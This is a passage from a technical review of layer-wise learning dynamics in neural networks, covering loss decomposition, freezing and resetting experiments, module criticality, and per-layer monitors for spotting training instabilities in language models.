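The score of 0.514 is close to chance. With random numbers, a carry reaches the tens digit 45% of the time and the hundreds digit 49.5% of the time, so a cluster containing all the tens and hundreds digits would score about 0.47. POLCA's best cluster was almost pure and held 74% of the carries, excluding digits that the clustering algorithm labeled as outliers.

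Part of the gap arises because the score is the best over all clusters, and POLCA clusters the data separately for each direction, while there is only one set of ordinary loss curves to cluster. Random directions had the same advantage and reached 0.902, so much of the success in finding carries comes from measuring each example along many directions. The Hessian directions matter more for finding hidden breakthroughs, since random directions found hardly any.

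The comparison with LCA is also limited, because the team followed only the 50 weights, out of 9 million, that were largest at the end of training. The result shows that a few individual weights are a poor basis for finding skills, but it doesn't test LCA summed over a layer, which is how Lan and colleagues found layers whose updates increased the loss.

A hidden breakthrough is a sudden change in one component of an example's loss. The example's total loss may stay smooth because other directions offset or blur the change. The method could therefore produce breakthroughs that don't correspond to any skill, but the cluster made up entirely of carrying examples is good evidence that at least some breakthroughs do.

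#### English text

Nobody has a list of the right skills for natural language. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a transformer with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia and tracked how the loss on 12,600 tokens changed along 30 directions, discarding four because the loss rose along them. They labelled each cluster of tokens automatically, using the parts of speech of its tokens and of the three tokens before each one, then refined the labels by hand.

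Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. In one cluster, the model has to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, one cluster contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and another contained similar-looking phrases with a different role, such as items in a list. When the loss on one of these clusters fell, the loss on the other rose, though usually by less. Clustering by ordinary loss found only a simpler pattern, the continuation of nouns that span several tokens, and it found no breakthroughs except very early in training.

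These results are harder to judge than the arithmetic ones. A cluster with a simple grammatical label may not correspond to anything the model learned as a unit, and the team did not test the clusters by removing the corresponding directions. The labels also describe only patterns in parts of speech, so the method may have found other skills that have no label.

Research with a different method supports the idea that the loss curve leaves out much of the structure of learning. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured when language models reached fixed accuracy levels on a set of tasks. Models reached these levels in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs, and usually mastered a composite task after its component tasks. The results show that skills appear in a regular order, but not that they appear suddenly.

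#### Scale and choice of directions

Kangaslahti and colleagues list two main obstacles to using POLCA on larger models. Finding the Hessian directions takes a lot of compute, and the method needs checkpoints at short intervals so that the curves contain enough detail to cluster. They think directions that are easier to compute might work, because the purity of the carrying clusters fell only modestly when they changed the basis. However, their test with random directions suggests that an easily computed basis could miss most hidden breakthroughs.

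They also consider the best choice of directions an open question. A direction of high curvature may combine several concepts, and requiring the directions to be at right angles to each other may prevent those concepts from being separated cleanly.

POLCA's main limit for monitoring layers is that it splits the loss by direction and example, but not by layer. Each direction includes parameters from every layer, so a breakthrough along it could come from one layer or from all of them. One could split each direction's share further by multiplying each layer's part of the movement by that layer's gradient. The hidden breakthroughs that Kangaslahti and colleagues found show that the total loss conceals when a model learns a skill, but they report results only by direction, so it remains open which layers learned the skill.

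## Experiments that freeze or reset single layers

A layer's share of the loss change describes what it did in one run. To find out whether the network needed that layer, researchers freeze or reset it. In freezing experiments, they hold the layer at its starting weights while the other layers train. In resetting experiments, they train the whole network, then replace one layer's weights with their starting values, values from an earlier checkpoint or new random values. Without any further training, they measure how much worse the network performs.

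The two designs can lead to different conclusions about the same layer. The two-weight network with output abx and target 6 starts at a = 1 and b = 5, with a loss of 0.5. The table shows five possible experiments on it.

| Experiment | Final a | Final b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train both weights | 1.19 | 5.04 | 0 |
| Freeze a at 1 and train b | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Train both, then reset a to 1 | 1 | 5.04 | 0.46 |
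| Train both, then reset b to 5 | 1.19 | 5 | 0.001 |
| Train both, then redraw b at random, say as 1 | 1.19 | 1 | 11.6 |

Freezing weight a does no lasting damage, because b makes up for it. Resetting a undoes nearly all the progress, because b can no longer adapt. A harmless freeze therefore shows that the network can do without training a layer if the other layers can adjust, while a harmless reset shows that it can do without the layer's changes if the others stay as trained. Neither result shows that the layer learned nothing. For example, a supplies most of the early gain when both weights train, even though freezing it only slows training.

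### Training one layer of a pretrained transformer

Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, reversed the freezing design by training one layer while holding all the others fixed. Their main model, π0.5, takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. It has 18 layers for images and text and 18 for actions. Before this training, it succeeded in 40% to 60% of its attempts at five simulated tasks.

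Training only action layer 14 gave about the same final success rate as training all the layers, and a higher rate on three of the five tasks. Training one of several neighbouring layers instead worked nearly as well. On one task, the final success rate ranged from 88% to 95% depending on which action layer the team trained, but from 49% to 93% depending on which image-and-text layer they trained. On three tasks with a real robot, single-layer and full training both succeeded in all 30 attempts, so those tasks were too easy to show a difference between the two.

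Two auxiliary networks, one that adjusts the robot's actions and one that scores them, also kept learning throughout. The robot model improved on all five simulated tasks even when it ran without these networks, so they don't explain the whole gain.

A frozen layer's output can change when its input changes. Jia and colleagues measured how each layer divides its attention, the weighting that decides how much one token draws on others. After they trained one action layer, later frozen layers shifted their attention towards action tokens and away from the instruction, much as they did under full training.

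Which layers need training depends on what the training is for. *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* (2026) continued the pretraining of language models and got the best results by freezing the deep layers and training the shallow ones. Training all layers came second, and freezing the shallow layers came last. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) found something similar in a text encoder, which normally learns by filling in masked words. Training it temporarily to predict the next word improved it. Freezing layers 0 to 7 during this phase reduced the resulting F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 61.6% to 59.3%, while freezing layers 8 to 14 reduced it only to 61.2%.

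That experiment also shows why results from the two designs aren't interchangeable. The model benefited only when its low layers were allowed to train, but copying the trained low layers into a model that had trained only on masked words gave worse representations than either original model. The paper attributes this to a mismatch with the higher layers, which had adapted to different low layers.

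### Parts that never train

Freezing a layer at random weights is harsher than freezing a pretrained layer, which already does something useful. Dong, Noci and colleagues (*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, 2025) trained small language models from scratch with some components fixed at their random starting values in every layer. In one version they froze the query and key weights, which determine how strongly each token draws on the earlier ones.

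The version with frozen weights had a loss of 3.07 on Wikipedia text, against 2.78 for the ordinary model, and 3.16 against 3.05 on educational web pages. The 0.29 gap on Wikipedia means its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was about a third higher. The model still looked up values in a list with 97% accuracy, which requires attention to the right token. It could do this because the attention pattern depends on the layer's input as well as its weights, and earlier components could learn to supply a suitable input. A model with a fixed random mixture in place of attention, which ignored the input, reached only 11% on the same task.

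Feed-forward layers mattered more than queries and keys for memorising arbitrary pairs of numbers. The model recalled 19% of the pairs with feed-forward layers frozen, 69% with queries and keys frozen, and 100% with everything trainable. Part of that difference is due to capacity, since freezing the feed-forward layers removed half of the trainable weights and freezing queries and keys removed only 8%.

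*Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) also froze attention at random weights, in transformers trained to classify sequences. This hardly affected performance, except on the Pathfinder task, and it improved performance on CIFAR-10. Freezing the feed-forward layers as well usually lowered performance. The paper concludes that training on labels alone made little effective use of the attention weights, though they may be valuable when a model is trained in another way.

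### Skipping layers in finished language models

Researchers can also disable a layer in a finished model, which removes its entire effect, including that of its starting weights. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) disabled each of the 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, in turn. Disabling layer 11 raised perplexity by 63,419%, which adds about 6.5 to the loss, while disabling layer 17 lowered perplexity by 0.6%. The intact model's loss does not show this difference between the layers.

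How much a layer matters also depends on what one measures after skipping it. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B on ten school-level mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed later layers' computations much less than skipping one in the first half. But the second-half layers were about equally important for predicting the current token. Skipping them only for earlier tokens had very little effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and does not build results that the model reuses.

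### Critical and ambient layers

The classic resetting experiments are in Zhang, Bengio and Singer's *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019). They saved a network's weights at the start of training and after every pass through the data. After training, they replaced one layer's weights with a saved version or a fresh random draw and measured the error on new images. They called a layer ambient if resetting it to its starting weights barely changed the error, and critical otherwise.

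In a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST, only the first layer was critical. Resetting the others to their starting weights reduced accuracy only slightly. But replacing any layer's weights with a fresh random draw, even in the ambient layers, reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. The fresh weights came from the same distribution as the starting weights, so the network needed the particular random weights that the other layers had trained alongside, like the weight b in the table above.

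Wider networks had more robust upper layers on MNIST. This trend was weaker on CIFAR-10, which is harder. The trend fits the count by Lanzillotta and Hofmann, in which the share of free directions grew with width and was larger in later layers.

VGG networks had more critical layers than the fully connected ones, again near the input. In ResNets, the critical blocks were spread through the network. ResNets are divided into stages, and the first block of each stage changes the size of the signal, so it can't pass its input on unchanged. The other blocks can, through their skip connections, and many of them tolerated being either reset or redrawn at random. The final classification layer has no skip connection, and it tolerated only the reset. Many blocks in the smaller ResNets were robust on CIFAR-10 but sensitive on ImageNet, so whether a layer is critical depends on the task as well as the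 architecture.

#### Several layers at once

Zhang and colleagues found that networks generally did badly when all their individually robust layers were reset together. With a better choice of layers, such as every other block, they could reset up to about half of them. Spacing also matters in language models. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports the effect of skipping eight layers of LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model. The model kept 94% of its original accuracy on school mathematics when the selection avoided neighbouring layers, but only 40% when it could include consecutive ones.

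Zhang and colleagues also trained ResNets with every block except the first in each stage either frozen from the start or removed. The table gives the error rates in per cent. The third column shows the average damage from resetting these blocks one at a time.

| Network and task | Ordinary training | One block reset | Group frozen | Group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
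| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.7 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.7 | 32.4 | 35.8 | 41.5 |

Freezing the whole group did far less damage than resetting it after training, because the remaining blocks could learn to work with the random ones. In the ImageNet ResNet-152, frozen random blocks were also clearly better than no blocks, so layers that never train can still contribute. But in both ResNet-50 rows, the network did better without the blocks.

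A layer that tolerates a reset to its starting weights may still have moved a lot during training, and comparing only its first and last weights can miss that movement. Zhang and colleagues trained most of their networks without weight decay or batch normalisation, but repeated some experiments with them. In some of those runs, for many layers, a reset to the starting weights did less harm than a reset to the weights after the first pass through the data. They suggest that aggressive early learning changed the layers a lot and that later training rebalanced them. On CIFAR-10, the weights were farther from their starting values after one pass than at the end of training, which fits this explanation, but the link was unclear on ImageNet.

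### How far a layer can go back

A reset is all or nothing. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, asked how far back towards its start a layer can go before performance suffers. They worked with modules, which are single weight matrices or convolutions, and moved one module at a time along the straight line from its final weights to its starting weights:

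θ_α = θ_start + α(θ_final − θ_start)

At α = 1 the module is fully trained, and at α = 0 it is back at the start. They also added random noise of size σ to see how wide the region of good weights is around each point on the line. The criticality of a module is the smallest value of

α² × ‖θ_final − θ_start‖² / σ²

for which the network's average training error stays below a chosen limit. Suppose a module moved a distance of 10 in training and tolerates noise of 0.1. If it can go back four fifths of the way, so that α = 0.2, its criticality is 400. If it can't go back at all, it is 10,000.

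Resetting most modules of a ResNet-18 to their starting weights had little effect, but one convolution in the second stage was critical. Similar patterns appeared with a different initialization scheme and with Adam instead of SGD.

Simpler measurements did not distinguish critical modules from non-critical ones. Chatterji and colleagues found no difference in how far the two kinds had moved from their starting weights, and Zhang and colleagues had found the same with other measures of distance. The spectrum of a module's weights (the strengths of the separate pieces into which a matrix splits) was also similar for both. Criticality itself can't be used to monitor a network during training, because computing it requires the final weights and many evaluations of the network.

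Chatterji and colleagues proved a bound on a network's error on new data that depends on the sum of its modules' criticalities. This sum ranked network designs by their performance on new data better than earlier measures did.

### Training only the normalisation parameters

Freezing nearly all of a network shows how little of each layer has to train. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) kept all of a ResNet's filters and its output layer at their random starting values and trained only the parameters of batch normalisation. Batch normalisation standardises each filter's output, multiplies it by a trainable number γ and adds another, β.

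A ResNet-110 has 1.7 million parameters, of which 8,300 belong to batch normalisation. Training those alone gave 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 93.3% for training everything. Deeper networks have more random filters to choose from and did better:

- ResNet-14, with 1,120 trainable numbers, reached 48%.
- ResNet-866, with 64,700 trainable numbers out of 14 million, reached 82%.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-200 reached 32% top-5 accuracy. Training the output layer as well raised this to 57%. Training the output layer alone gave 2.7%, so most of the accuracy came from the parameters trained inside the network.

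In effect this is training in a small subspace, but one with carefully chosen directions. When Frankle and colleagues trained the same number of randomly chosen weights per filter instead, they got only 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 4% on ImageNet. The difference is partly explained by γ's ability to switch a filter off. Training pushed γ close to zero for between a quarter and a half of the filters, which selected the useful random features.

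The filters in these networks were not trained, yet every layer's output changed in a useful way. Filter weights make up over 99% of the parameters, but checking only them would miss all of the learning. The 24-point gap in the ResNet-110 shows that training the filters still helps a lot.

### The order in which layers settle

If some layers finish learning early, engineers could stop training them. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) looked for such layers by comparing each layer's activations during training with its activations at the end. Their method records every neuron's output on the same set of images and keeps the directions that explain 99% of the variance. It then finds the linear transformations that best align the two sets of outputs and averages the resulting correlations. The comparison ignores changes that a linear transformation can undo, such as reordering the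 neurons.

In a convolutional network and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, layers generally settled in order from the input upward, except for the very top ones. The team therefore tried freeze training, in which each layer stops training at a time proportional to its position. In a ten-layer network, for example, the third layer would stop after 30% of the run. This saved computation and improved accuracy on new images. Lan and colleagues, however, gained nothing by freezing their ResNet's first layer partway through training.

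*Which Layer is Learning Faster?* reports the same tendency and attributes it to flatter minima in the shallow layers, which make their gradients steadier and their training faster. It also finds that shallow layers tend to learn the smooth, low-frequency parts of the target function and deep layers the finer detail. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists other explanations from the literature, including that shallow layers stay closer to their starting weights and that their gradients vanish as the loss gets smaller. If the vanishing-gradient explanation is right, a shallow layer may stop changing because it no longer gets a useful signal rather than because it has finished learning.

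*GradES* (2025), a modern form of freeze training, freezes each weight matrix during language model fine-tuning once the matrix's gradient falls below a threshold. In models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, it had frozen most of the matrices about 40% of the way through fine-tuning. In a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it froze none until later.

Results from pretraining from scratch give less support for freezing layers early. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) compared checkpoints of three small Pythia language models with their final versions. Only the first two layers settled before the end of training, and only in its last third.

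#### When a freeze does damage

The timing of a freeze can matter as much as the choice of layer. Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, trained a four-layer transformer on puzzles about potions that change the properties of stones. The model learned in stages, first narrowing down the possible answers and then finding the exact one. Each layer had a period when freezing it delayed the later stages.

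A single run of a freezing experiment can mislead, because the effect of freezing a layer can depend on the random seed. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), a two-layer model normally took 19,500 steps to learn addition. Freezing the output layer for the first 1,000 steps delayed this to 33,500 steps, while freezing the input layer brought it forward to 11,500. With another random seed, both freezes delayed learning.

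#### Settling in order while learning in step

Layers can settle from the bottom up even if they make their largest gains at the same steps, as Lan and colleagues found, if the moves differ in size. Suppose two layers both move mainly at steps 100, 200 and 300, each in a fixed direction. The lower layer moves by 8, 1 and 1 units, and the upper layer by 4, 3 and 3. After step 100, the lower layer has covered 80% of its total distance and the upper layer only 40%.

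Some of the bottom-up pattern may also come from the way Raghu and colleagues measured it. An upper layer's activations depend on all the layers below, so they can keep changing after its own weights have stopped. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing the weights with their final values. In its three-layer transformer, the token embeddings settled into a usable form first, and the layers above them then changed faster. That order isn't universal either. In the small transformer that Eichin and colleagues trained on modular addition, the embeddings became influential last.

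## Layer-level monitors tested in language model training

Freezing or resetting a layer requires a finished model or extra training runs. To find a fault while a large model is still training, engineers need measurements they can take from each layer during the run. A good measurement would respond to the fault before the loss does, raise few false alarms and add little computation. Researchers have tested several candidates on language models, mostly small ones, and usually on one kind of fault at a time.

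### Gradient norms and step sizes

The simplest statistics take almost no extra compute. Software that logs the gradient norm of the whole network already computes each layer's contribution to it. A layer's update-to-weight ratio, the norm of its update divided by the norm of its weights, takes only slightly more.

A layer's gradient norm can look normal even when its update-to-weight ratio shows a problem. In the first step of the two-weight network that starts at a = 1 and b = 5, a moves by 0.05, or 5% of its size, and b moves by 0.01, or 0.2%. If a bug froze b, its gradient would still be −1, so its gradient norm would look normal, and the loss curve would look almost normal too. But the update-to-weight ratio of b would be zero from the first step.

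Gradient norms are harder to interpret in language model training. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) reports that gradients in pretraining are very small compared with the weights, partly because each step averages gradients across 100,000 to 10 million tokens. A tiny gradient is therefore normal. It doesn't mean that a layer has stopped learning, because Adam rescales the gradient before each step.

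That rescaling can itself cause trouble. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the step by the square root of that average. If a layer's gradients almost vanish, the average typically decays by 0.1% per step. After 1,000 steps it has fallen to 37% of its old value, so a gradient of a given size produces a step 65% longer. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found this decay in the embeddings and in some attention weights before each of seven loss spikes in a 10-million-parameter transformer. In a model with 187 million parameters, the gradient norms of some layers shrank before a spike. A falling gradient norm can therefore be a warning, but noise from the random batches made the exact timing of a spike hard to predict.

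In *MSign*, Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026) identified another early sign of exploding gradients, the stable rank of the weight matrices. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries divided by the square of its largest singular value. A matrix with ten equal nonzero singular values has a stable rank of 10, and one dominated by a single singular value has a stable rank near 1. In a small language model, stable rank fell quickly before the gradients exploded, while the effects of neighbouring layers became more aligned. Ren and colleagues proved that the two changes together make gradients grow exponentially with depth. Their optimiser, which periodically restores stable rank, prevented gradient explosions in models with 5 million to 3 billion parameters and added less than 7% to the computation. Because restoring stable rank prevented the explosions, its fall is probably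 part of their cause.

In other runs, measuring the parts separately helped engineers to find the cause after the loss had already misbehaved:

- The developers of *IntFold* (2025), a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, traced repeated loss spikes to enormous activations. These first appeared in later layers and moved to earlier ones as training went on. The developers began to skip any training example whose activations exceeded 40,000, and found that extra normalisation made spikes much rarer.
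- *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes spikes from which the loss never recovered by itself. Immediately after a spike, a spectral measure of the feed-forward matrices lost nearly all its variation, while the attention matrices looked much as before.
- *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) links spikes to instability in the output layer. Trainable scaling factors in the normalisation layers made sudden spikes much less prominent, but a slower instability could still develop in long runs.

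### What large runs show

Published accounts of large runs, such as those for *K2-V2* and *K2-Horizon*, mostly describe global metrics. In K2-Horizon, a rising gradient norm was a weak warning of a spike. During the first phase of pretraining the largest model, each standard deviation of increase in the norm over the last ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9. But spikes were rare, with 267 episodes in 210,000 steps, or about 0.13% per step. A rise of three standard deviations would increase this to only about 0.9%, so an alarm at that level would be wrong about 99 times out of 100.

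Many of the spikes were also harmless. Half of those left in that phase's final training history lasted four steps or fewer. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) explains that a single jump in the gradient norm can come from an unusually difficult batch. It treats persistent growth, repeated extreme values or a simultaneous rise in validation loss as better evidence of instability.

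About 20,000 steps into a later stage of training, the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model's scores fell by about 28 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and 15 on school mathematics, but the loss did not spike. Both scores had recovered by the next evaluation. Layer-level records might have helped show whether something had gone wrong in the model or only in the evaluation.

### Monitors designed around a known fault

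Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, start from a particular fault instead of a general statistic. They ask which internal state the fault keeps changing and what pattern those changes should leave, then measure that pattern in a form close to what the affected part of the network computes.

#### Rounding errors in attention

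The first fault occurs in FlashAttention, a widely used program that computes attention without storing the full table of scores between tokens. At low numerical precision, its backward pass can add biased errors to the weight updates. Random errors partly cancel, so their sum grows like √n over n samples, while the sum of a consistent bias grows like n. If each sample adds a bias of 0.01 and random noise of size 1, the accumulated bias is as large as the accumulated noise after 10,000 samples. The accumulated updates then concentrate in a few directions.

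Huang and colleagues measure how widely the updates from the last 500 steps spread over different directions. They use updates because the weights still contain a large contribution from their random starting values, which masks recent changes.

They trained a model with 8 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active for any token, and deliberately cut off digits in the backward pass of FlashAttention. The table compares the most severe version of the fault with a healthy run at step 15,000.

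| Measurement of the attention weights | Share of the healthy run's value |
|---|---|
| Stable rank of recent updates | 51% |
| Spread of recent updates over directions | 87% |
| Stable rank of the weights | 96% |
| Spread of the weights over directions | 97% |
| Size of recent updates | 104% |

At this point the loss and the gradient norm were still falling, and accuracy on a language test was still improving. The loss began to rise at about step 19,000, so the spectrum of the updates gave around 4,000 steps of warning. A monitor that tracked only the size of the updates would have detected almost nothing.

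Attention scores depend on the query weights W_q and the key weights W_k only through the product W_q W_kᵀ, so the team also measured the first-order change in this product. With milder faults, the spread fell further below its healthy value for the product than for the separate weights. In the middle version of the fault, the loss turned up at step 36,000. At step 35,000, the spread was 25.8% below the healthy value for the product and 16.6% below it for the separate weights. In the mildest version, the gaps were 9.9% and 3.5%, and the team marks no upturn in the loss for that run, so a 10% gap might be a very early warning or a false alarm.

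The test also included a healthy run with the same settings for comparison. Huang and colleagues note that healthy updates can have low rank too, so the signal is the difference in rank from the healthy run. Few engineers can afford a second copy of a large run, so most would have to compare against a smaller model or an earlier run, and how well that works is unknown.

#### Routers that stop choosing

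The second monitor is for mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router in each layer chooses which of many sub-networks, called experts, handle each token. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the router picks 6 of 128 experts. Routing can become so concentrated that one expert dominates the result for each token.

Engineers sometimes monitor the similarity between the router's weights for different experts, although adding the same vector to every expert's weights can raise this similarity without changing any of the router's choices. The average similarity is 0 in GPT-OSS-120B and about 0.5 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, yet their routers spread probability equally widely across experts. Huang and colleagues measure this spread directly as the entropy of the router's probabilities for each token, which is largest when all experts are equally likely and zero when one expert has all the probability.

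The team varied the training settings instead of injecting a fault. Without a loss term that balances the load between experts, higher learning rates made entropy fall earlier and further. With the balancing term, entropy recovered in several runs but stayed low at the highest learning rate, 0.05. An early fall therefore does not prove lasting trouble. The team reports no lead time for this monitor comparable to the 4,000 steps for attention.

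A fixed alarm level would also be hard to choose. In the released DeepSeek-V4-Flash models, entropy averages about half its maximum and is much lower in the deepest layers. Huang and colleagues do not settle whether this pattern is a stable feature of the design or a flaw from training.

#### Which part, but not yet which layer

Each monitor responded mainly to its own part of the network. Under the severe attention fault, the attention measure was about 13% below the healthy run at step 15,000, while router entropy differed by less than 0.6%. Removing the balancing term at low learning rates changed router entropy by about 16% over the run and the attention measure by less than 2%.

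This helps an engineer tell an attention fault from a routing fault. It doesn't yet show that the method can find a faulty layer, because the team applied the attention fault throughout the network and mostly reported averages over the 28 layers. The calculation gives a value for each layer, so injecting a fault into a single known layer could test this.

The calculation is fairly fast. For matrices of size 1,000, a shortcut reduced the time from 166 to 3.4 milliseconds on one chip. At that speed, checking every attention head in a 28-layer model with 16 heads per layer would take about 1.5 seconds. The calculation also requires a saved copy of the attention weights from 500 steps earlier.

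Huang and colleagues argue that such faults don't show in the loss of an overparameterised model because they push the weights in directions that currently have little effect on it. This extends the intrinsic dimension argument to damage, but they support it only by citing the theory of very wide networks, and their experiment doesn't test it. The loss may have changed late simply because the errors needed time to add up.

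### Comparing training with a layer-by-layer fit

Another way to judge a run is to check whether a simpler procedure can do better. In *Data-Aware Training Quality Monitoring and Certification for Reliable Deep Learning*, Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2024) build a reference network one layer at a time. For each layer, they use least squares to find the weights that bring its input as close as possible to the desired final output, then apply the layer's nonlinear function and pass the result to the next layer.

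The loss of this network is the first of their "YES bounds". If the trained network has a higher loss, its weights cannot be the best available, because the reference weights are better. The team gets stricter references by using outputs from the trained network's own layers as intermediate targets. Training is in the red zone when the loss is above all the references, in the yellow zone when it is between the highest and the lowest, and in the green zone when it is below them all.

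The tests used small fully connected networks. In a task that removes noise from short signals, the loss levelled off in the yellow zone when training used batches of 500. The reference showed that better weights existed, even though the flat loss curve looked like convergence. On 5,000 MNIST digits, a learning rate of 0.0001 left the loss near the bottom of the yellow zone. A rate of 0.0005 brought it into the green zone after about 30 passes through the data, and the trained network classified 95% of the test digits correctly.

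Yeganegi and colleagues consider passing the test necessary but not sufficient for optimal training. The test also evaluates the network as a whole, so a loss above the reference shows that something is wrong but not which layer is responsible.

#### Transformers

Transformer layers have no such least-squares solution, so Eamaz, Yeganegi and Soltanalian (2026), in *Trust, but Verify*, briefly train each reference layer to reproduce the trained model's activations on a small sample of text. They freeze each layer before training the next, then train a new output layer on the language task.

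Each reference layer can copy the same layer of the trained model or any later one. For a four-layer model, the plan [1, 2, 3, 4] copies every layer, while [3, 3, 3, 4] makes the first three reference layers copy the output of layer 3. A model with many layers has far too many possible plans to test them all, so the team tests up to eight and records the lowest loss each has reached so far.

In a four-layer model with 64-dimensional activations, trained on 100,000 tokens, ordinary training beat seven of eight two-layer references within 15 epochs, all except the one that copied layers 1 and 4. The references were fitted on one batch, which is only 256 tokens for this model.

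In the larger test, Eamaz and colleagues fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on Wikipedia text while restricting many of its weights to two or three possible values, which makes a model much smaller but harder to train. In the run with two values and the lower learning rate, the best reference used the final layer's output as the target for 23 of the model's 26 layers, and ordinary training levelled off without beating it. The team infers that most of the middle layers are effectively redundant for this data and this kind of training, and sees this as an argument for removing layers.

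#### Are the middle layers redundant?

The experiment shows that 23 layers can do well without separate targets. It doesn't show that the model could work without those layers, because the best reference still has 26 layers and all of them compute something.

The five-layer references are better evidence because they are actually shorter. With three-valued weights and the higher learning rate, a plan that copied layers 1 and 2 and then the last layer three times roughly matched ordinary training until convergence. It also did well on test text. But its target was the output of the full model, so the original 26 layers had already computed the activations it had to match. Matching known activations on a small sample can be much easier than finding them.

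The result also changes with the settings. At the lower learning rate, the strongest five-layer references included one whose target layers were 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and another whose target layers were 2, 3, 6, 8 and 10. If a good reference shows which layers matter, the last layers matter most in one run and are not needed in the other.

When a reference beats ordinary training, the result may also reflect how the model was trained more than anything about its layers. Eamaz and colleagues expect the plan that copies every layer in order to do best when a model is well trained. In the two-valued runs it was one of the weakest references, so by their standard these models were poorly optimised. The comparison also favours the references, because each keeps its best loss so far while the training loss can rise again.

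A direct test would remove the middle layers, fine-tune the shorter model and compare it with the original on new text. Resetting experiments give reason for caution, because layers that can each be reset without harm often can't all be reset together.

### Spectra that averages hide

Engineers can also compare the weight matrices of different layers without running the model. In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve to the spectrum of each matrix to get an exponent, α, that describes how quickly its strongest components fall off. Values between 2 and 6 are supposed to indicate a healthy matrix. The share of matrices in that range is a simple summary of the whole model.

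Researchers trained a 600-million-parameter language model four times, changing one thing each time. The last two runs used altered data only in the first half of training.

| Training run | Share of matrices with α between 2 and 6 at the end |
|---|---|
| Diverse data | 78.6% |
| Diverse data, learning rate kept high | 61.2% |
| A tenth of the early data, repeated ten times | 81.3% |
| Early data rewritten in common words and standard forms | 77.2% |

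The global share changed clearly with the learning rate but barely differed between runs with different data. The percentages are consistent with a total of 224 matrices, seven for each of the 32 layers, so the first and last runs differ by only three matrices. Layer by layer, however, the attention value matrices in the upper layers kept unusually high exponents after training on rewritten data, while their exponents mostly returned to normal in the run with repeated data.

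Two statistics of the weight updates helped to separate the effects of the learning rate from those of the data. The variance of the weight changes within each layer responded to the learning rate but hardly to the data. The change in each matrix's effective rank responded more strongly to the data. An engineer who sees an abnormal layer could use both statistics to decide whether to check the learning rate or the data first.

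Global summaries also did not reflect large differences between released models. Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, which handles images and text, has the same healthy share (69.05%) as its text-only ancestor. But its value matrices in layers 2 to 20 differ from the ancestor's by about 140% to 150% of their original size and are almost uncorrelated with them. Most other layers changed by about 20%.

Zou and colleagues removed repeated prompts from a multimodal model's training data. Scores improved in four of five groups of tests, but the global share of healthy matrices fell from 61.6% to 58.9%. The clearest improvement was in layers 2, 10 and 27, where exponents had been about 18 to 22 when the data included the repeated prompts.

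This is good evidence that an average over layers can hide differences between them, but weaker evidence that the exponent measures a layer's health. The comparisons between released models are correlations, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge, and the controlled runs used only one model size. Zou and colleagues suggest using such measurements during training but did not test them as alarms.

La, Ugail and colleagues (2026), in *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, recorded the mean activation at four depths of image classifiers after every epoch and combined the four signals into one stability index. In a DenseNet-121, the index settled seven epochs before accuracy levelled off. In a pretrained vision transformer, it first settled nine epochs after accuracy levelled off, then became unstable again. Each of the nine configurations was run only once, and no single threshold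 worked for all of them. The index also needs the highest and lowest values from the whole run, so in this form it can't be used during training.

### False alarms and the lack of shared tests

Monitoring every layer raises the chance of a false alarm. If a check wrongly flags a healthy layer 1% of the time and the errors are independent, checking 28 layers will flag at least one of them about 25% of the time. Engineers can require an abnormal value to persist or to appear in several layers, but then the warning comes later.

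*Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) computes a risk score from how each layer transforms its input. The score clearly separated runs that converged from runs that diverged, but it was much less reliable as a probability, with an average calibration error of 28 percentage points. The approximation behind the score also fitted the late layers of GPT-2 worse than the early ones, so an alarm threshold that suits one layer may not suit another.

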